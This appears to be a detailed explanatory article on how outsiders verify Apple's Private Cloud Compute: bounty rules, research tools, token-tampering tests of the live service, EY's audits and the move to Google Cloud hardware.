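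Apple's October 2026 list of bounty categories gives the same maximum awards for PCC as two years earlier. In October 2025, Apple announced that it was doubling its top award for iPhone flaws to $2 million, for exploit chains comparable to mercenary spyware, and that bonuses could take a payout above $5 million. PCC and iPhone rewards were comparable when the PCC bounties launched, but the top PCC award is now half the top iPhone award before bonuses. PCC researchers also cannot earn the main bonuses, which are for flaws in beta software and bypasses of Lockdown Mode, a high-security setting for people at unusual risk. The PCC server software has no beta releases, and Lockdown Mode does not apply to it.

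A skilled researcher who wants to earn as much as possible now has more reason to study iPhones. The effect on PCC research is hard to estimate, because some people will study PCC out of curiosity, for publicity or because the VRE is free. Selmanaj did his work as part of his company's research into AI security.

Apple's bounty rules also affect what the public learns. Researchers who disclose a flaw before Apple has fixed it lose their reward. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days, so a shortage of published flaws is weak evidence that a recent release is sound. Apple also excludes reports about third-party hardware and software. This could matter for the nodes in Google's data centres, where researchers may have to report a flaw in an Intel or NVIDIA component to that company instead.

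In June 2026, Apple also made it harder to submit many reports at once by introducing a cap on submissions and a 30-day cool-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. Apple was responding to a surge in reports from people using language models, which have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws. Under its rules, Apple can stop processing a person's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly submit ineligible ones, including AI-generated findings that nobody has properly validated.

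The VRE could help serious researchers meet this standard. If they or an AI model spot a possible flaw, the researchers can build a working demonstration on a virtual node before contacting Apple. AI agents could also use the VRE to search PCC releases far more thoroughly than people have so far, since an agent can test thousands of ideas without accessing a live service.

### A bootloader and a virtual iPhone

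Some researchers have used Apple's tools for work that has little to do with PCC. They have reportedly studied iBoot, which starts iPhones as well as PCC nodes, so a flaw in the shared code could affect far more machines than just Apple's servers. No detailed account of that work seems to be public.

The *vphone-cli* project uses the PCC research infrastructure to boot a virtual iPhone with iOS 26. Each of pengcff's successful tests combined iPhone 16 software with a build of cloudOS, the operating system for PCC nodes. To run *vphone-cli*, the Mac's owner has to turn off two of the computer's security protections, because the project depends on virtualization features that Apple normally reserves for itself.

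This gives people some of what Apple's Security Research Device Program offers, without having to apply or sign a loan agreement. The virtual phone is poorly suited to research into cellular radios, cameras or physical attacks, but it could be very useful for studying iOS itself. Apple accepts evidence from virtual systems in at least one situation. If it has paused a researcher's reports, it will still consider one that clearly demonstrates the flaw in "a fully packaged virtualization of iOS or macOS."

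## What tests of the live service and audits add

Researchers running a local copy of the server software cannot tell which checks Apple has switched on in production, or whether a server with a valid certificate is a genuine, untampered Apple machine. Outsiders have gathered some evidence on both points. Dittmar and colleagues sent requests to the live service from devices they had modified, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) examined how Apple prepares and certifies its servers.

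### How the relay and tokens hide the user

Apple provides PCC free of charge, so it needs some way to stop a device from sending unlimited requests. It could make users log in, but then the server would know who had written each prompt. Apple instead splits the information among several parties:

| Party | What it receives | What it should not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Service | Proof that the user and device may use PCC | Anything about later requests |
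| Relay operator | The device's internet address and encrypted traffic | What the traffic contains |
| Token Granting Service | The long-lived token | The user's identity or address |
| PCC gateway | A one-time token and an encrypted request | What the request contains, or who sent it |
| PCC node | The prompt and both tokens | The user's identity or address |

The relay uses a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. Its operator can still see that someone at a certain address is using PCC, and when.

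Apple issues the long-lived token, called a token granting token (TGT), for one user on one device. It lets the device obtain one-time tokens (OTTs). Blind signatures prevent Apple from recognising a token it issued earlier and using it to trace a request back to an account.

In simplified form, let the number t represent the token. Apple's signing key has a public exponent e, a private exponent d and a modulus N. The device chooses a random number r and sends Apple

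t · rᵉ mod N

which looks random to Apple. Apple signs it by raising it to the power d:

(t · rᵉ)ᵈ = tᵈ · r mod N

The device divides by r and keeps tᵈ, which is a valid signature on t. When the device later presents the token, Apple can check the signature, but it has never seen t or tᵈ before, so it cannot tell which device it signed the token for.

### Tampering with the tokens

Dittmar and colleagues first traced how Apple's devices handle a request, mainly on a Mac mini with some of its security protections turned off. The devices used Apple's published protocol. The researchers then altered the tokens that a Mac stores in its system keychain, a protected database of credentials, to see whether PCC still answered.

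| What the researchers changed | Response from PCC |
|---|---|
| Swapped in another Mac's TGT, its OTTs, or both | Worked in all three cases |
| Gave expired OTTs a new expiry date on the Mac | Refused |
| Used the same OTT again | Worked between two and five times |
| Replaced the whole TGT with zeros | Refused |
| Replaced only the TGT's type, nonce and signature with zeros | Worked |
| Replaced the TGT's challenge or public key identifier with zeros | Refused |

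None of these experiments exposed anyone's prompt. They mostly revealed weaknesses in the controls that protect Apple from abuse of its service.

To reject used OTTs, the gateway has to keep a record of each one until it expires. If Apple runs several gateways that share these records with a delay, a token might work a few times before all of them have its record. That would fit the results, though the researchers did not establish the cause. Reuse could harm privacy a little, because receiving the same OTT twice would show a gateway that both requests came from one device. But the researchers had to restore a used token from a backup to reuse it, so this shouldn't affect ordinary users.

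Mixed tokens worked even though, according to Apple's documentation, PCC verifies that the OTT came from the TGT. Again, skipping this check doesn't reduce users' privacy, but it makes it somewhat harder for Apple to trace heavy use to the device responsible.

The unchecked signature is more surprising, because Apple's published source code does check it. A forged TGT doesn't give free access, since the sender still needs a valid OTT. But Apple includes the TGT in each request so that it can block abusive devices in future, and forged TGTs could let attackers evade the block. The missing check might also help a privacy-minded user with a modified Mac. Each TGT has its own random nonce, so replacing the nonce and signature with zeros would give the node less information to recognise the user by.

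This is the most important finding for anyone relying on the published code, because a careful reader of the source would have believed that Apple's servers checked the signature. The same could happen with a check that protects users. Outsiders would have trouble noticing unless they could test the check from their own devices, as they could with the tokens.

### The salt that links requests

The researchers also found that Apple departs from Privacy Pass, the standard on which it modelled its tokens. In Privacy Pass, each token's nonce is random. Apple calculates the nonce of an OTT as

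nonce = SHA-256(TGT ‖ salt)

where the salt is a separate value stored with each OTT and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Anyone who holds the TGT, the salt and the OTT can repeat the calculation and confirm that they belong together. With several such sets, they can work out which requests came from the same device. Dittmar and colleagues classed this as a vulnerability, but noted that Apple gives all three values only to the node that processes the request.

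That greatly limits the damage. The node could probably link requests even without the salt, because each request from a device contains the same TGT until the device replaces it. A node that kept records could therefore tell that one device had sent ten requests, but not whose device it was. If one of the prompts contained the user's name, though, the node could attribute all ten to that person.

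Users therefore depend on nodes deleting their records, and on devices spreading requests over many nodes so that no single node sees much. The salt also seems to bring Apple little benefit at present, because it exists to support a check that an OTT came from a particular TGT, and the live service does not enforce that check.

Apple clarified its documentation in response to the findings but did not change the protocol. That is defensible for the reused and mixed tokens, which mainly affect Apple. It is less satisfying for the salt, because Apple could reduce the linkable data that a compromised node receives.

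### Do answers depend on earlier requests?

The researchers also built a chat program that sent each prompt to PCC without the earlier conversation. If an answer had drawn on a previous prompt, a node would probably have stored that prompt. They report that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests, as Apple's design requires, but they give little detail about the test.

Even a thorough version of the test would be weak evidence that nodes delete data, because a server could save every prompt without using any of them in an answer. The test is better at ruling out a hidden memory that personalises responses. The researchers also repeated selected requests between December 2025 and early March 2026 and got the same results. That is some evidence against Apple continually training the live model on users' prompts, since this would probably have changed some answers.

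Apple's usage limits restrict how much outsiders can test. A TGT allowed about 1,000 requests, then stopped working until the next day. Another limit disabled a TGT for one to two months, and the researchers once triggered it with only 400 consecutive requests a day. These limits make sense for a free service, but they make rare faults much harder to find on the live service than on a virtual node.

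### How Apple certifies a server

A user's device trusts a PCC node partly because Apple has signed a certificate for it. If an attacker obtained a certificate for a key they controlled, they could falsely attest that their machine was running an approved release. Devices might then send it prompts that the attacker could read. Researchers cannot check for this by inspecting the software, which makes EY's examination of the certification process important.

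Apple signs certificates in batches at what it calls ceremonies, each of which may cover thousands of nodes. According to Apple's description in the EY report for the year to 30 April 2026, people from three separate Apple teams must take part. They confirm that they have an approved version of a toolkit, then use it to automate most of the work. The toolkit runs five checks on every node, and a node that fails any of them gets no certificate. Apple keeps its certificate authority offline, and the toolkit has controls to confirm that the devices holding the signing keys have not issued certificates outside a ceremony.

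Apple wants the process to preserve a chain of custody for the hardware, confirm that the chips are authentic and have not been tampered with, and ensure that each node's configuration meets Apple's published policies. During a ceremony, the toolkit also compares the node's software measurements with approved values from the transparency log.

Requiring three teams makes it much harder for one dishonest employee to certify a rogue server. It offers less protection against Apple itself, because all three teams work for the company and senior management could tell them all to certify one.

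### EY's opinion and its exclusions

EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective throughout the year to 30 April 2026, as it had in its first report, which covered 31 July 2024 to 31 July 2025. The reports use the SOC 3 format, in which an auditor gives the public a summary opinion on a company's internal controls. Apple had published four by July 2026. Each covers 12 months and starts about three months after the previous one, so the periods overlap heavily and the reports are not independent tests.

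EY signed the first report on 4 February 2026, about 15 months after Apple Intelligence launched, so Apple's customers had used PCC for more than a year before they could read any audit of it. EY was quicker with the later report, signing it eight weeks after the period it covered ended.

The audit is valuable because EY could examine internal records and procedures that Apple does not show to security researchers. But readers cannot judge how demanding the examination was, because the public report does not include the number of ceremonies EY observed, the number of nodes it tested, or a list of any problems it found. Apple commissioned the audit, as companies normally do, although professional standards required EY to be independent.

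EY excluded several matters that users might assume it had covered:

- It gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services.
- It did not evaluate Apple's wider programme for managing cybersecurity risks.
- It did not test physical security at the outside data centres that Apple uses, which belong to Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. Apple expects these companies to control access to the buildings and keep camera images for 90 days, and it reviews their own audit reports each year.
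- It did not examine users' devices, or requests that go to ChatGPT instead of PCC.

The exclusion of physical security matters because an intruder in one of those buildings might tamper with a server after it had passed Apple's checks. PCC has other defences against this, including random routing, but EY's opinion provides no direct evidence about the locks and guards.

It is also hard to tell how far the opinion supports Apple's promise to delete prompts. EY found reasonable assurance that Apple met its service commitments, and Apple's list of those commitments includes keeping decrypted data only for as long as a request needs it. But EY examined the system that provisions nodes, and the public report does not describe any tests of deletion. The opinion is therefore weak evidence about what the servers do with a prompt, though it is good evidence that Apple follows its procedure for certifying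 them.

EY wrote its report for Apple, members of the Security Research Device Program and Apple's enterprise customers. In a notice at the front, EY states that anyone else may read the report but may not rely on it.

### Extending PCC to Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would run some new Apple Intelligence workloads on Google Cloud, including complex reasoning and tasks in which a model uses software tools. Apple had built the models for these features with Google, using technology from its Gemini family. The original Apple silicon nodes remained in service.

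The change makes verification harder because users now depend on more companies. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, described what each part of the hardware does. TDX, a feature of Intel's processors, isolates a virtual machine from the host computer's software. Google's Titan chip helps check that the machine starts with the right software. NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics chips run the models in a protected mode. According to NVIDIA, this mode encrypts data as it moves between components and lets other software check that the chip is genuine before sending it anything sensitive.

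Apple also counts everything from the firmware to the application as part of the system that users must trust, so its transparency requirement covers the host software outside the virtual machine. It keeps the attested keys in a separate virtual machine, isolated from outside inputs. For each request, a dedicated process reads the network data first, so an attacker who breaks that process with a malformed message should gain less access to the rest of the node.

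Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. The ledger identifies approved machines, as the transparency log does for approved software, so an attacker who secretly replaced a server would also need to get the new hardware into the ledger. Apple did not say in its announcement whether outsiders could inspect the ledger, which would affect how useful it is as public evidence.

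The attestation of sensitive components has separate roots of trust from at least two vendors, so an attacker who had stolen one vendor's signing key would still need to defeat another vendor's hardware. This improves on the original nodes in one respect, because Apple alone supplied their root of trust, but it does not prevent Apple from approving a harmful release.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* overstated the result by calling it cryptographic proof that no operator can access the data at any point. The cryptography can identify hardware and software, but users' privacy also depends on the chips resisting physical attack and the software having no serious bugs.

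InfoQ also quoted Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. If the design works, Google has no readable prompts to hand over. An order to modify the machines would be more worrying. Any hardware added under such an order should be absent from the ledger, and altered host software should fail attestation, but no outsider appears to have tested either defence.

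Early users also had less protection than Apple's full design provides, because Apple planned to phase in the safeguards during a preview over the summer of 2026. It did not say which were missing at the start. In July, Apple added a pop-up that asks users for permission before sending their data to Google Cloud, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026). Dittmar and colleagues had found no such notice for requests to the original PCC nodes.

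### What Apple had delivered by December 2026

Apple promised to give researchers the same depth of access to the Google-hosted nodes as to the original ones. There is little public evidence that it had done so by early December 2026:

| Promise | Timing Apple gave | Evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all binaries | None | No confirmation |
| Provide public research tools | None | No announcement by 9 October |
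| Give researchers access to live nodes in research mode | Programme details later in 2026 | No announcement by 9 October |
| Update the Security Guide | Later in 2026 | Apple revised the guide in July and August, but it is unclear whether it added the promised material |

The October date comes from Apple's security research blog, which at the time listed no post about PCC after the June announcement. This is only moderate evidence of a delay, because Apple could have added binaries or tools without a blog post, or released them in the following two months. Its own deadlines were not until the end of the year. It is also unclear whether Google or Apple has published the code for the host software, which Patil and Lagar-Cavilla described as open source and said would allow independent inspection.

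The token experiments and EY's audits tell us little about the nodes in Google's data centres. Dittmar and colleagues finished their measurements in March 2026, and EY's latest audit period ended in April, before Apple announced the extension. Outsiders must therefore rely mainly on the companies' own descriptions of those nodes.

With access to live nodes, researchers could look for data left in the memory of a real NVIDIA chip, which they cannot do on a Mac, and test whether Intel's isolation holds when the host machine is hostile. How much they learn will depend on how many people Apple admits, what it lets them publish, and how closely a node in research mode resembles one that serves users.
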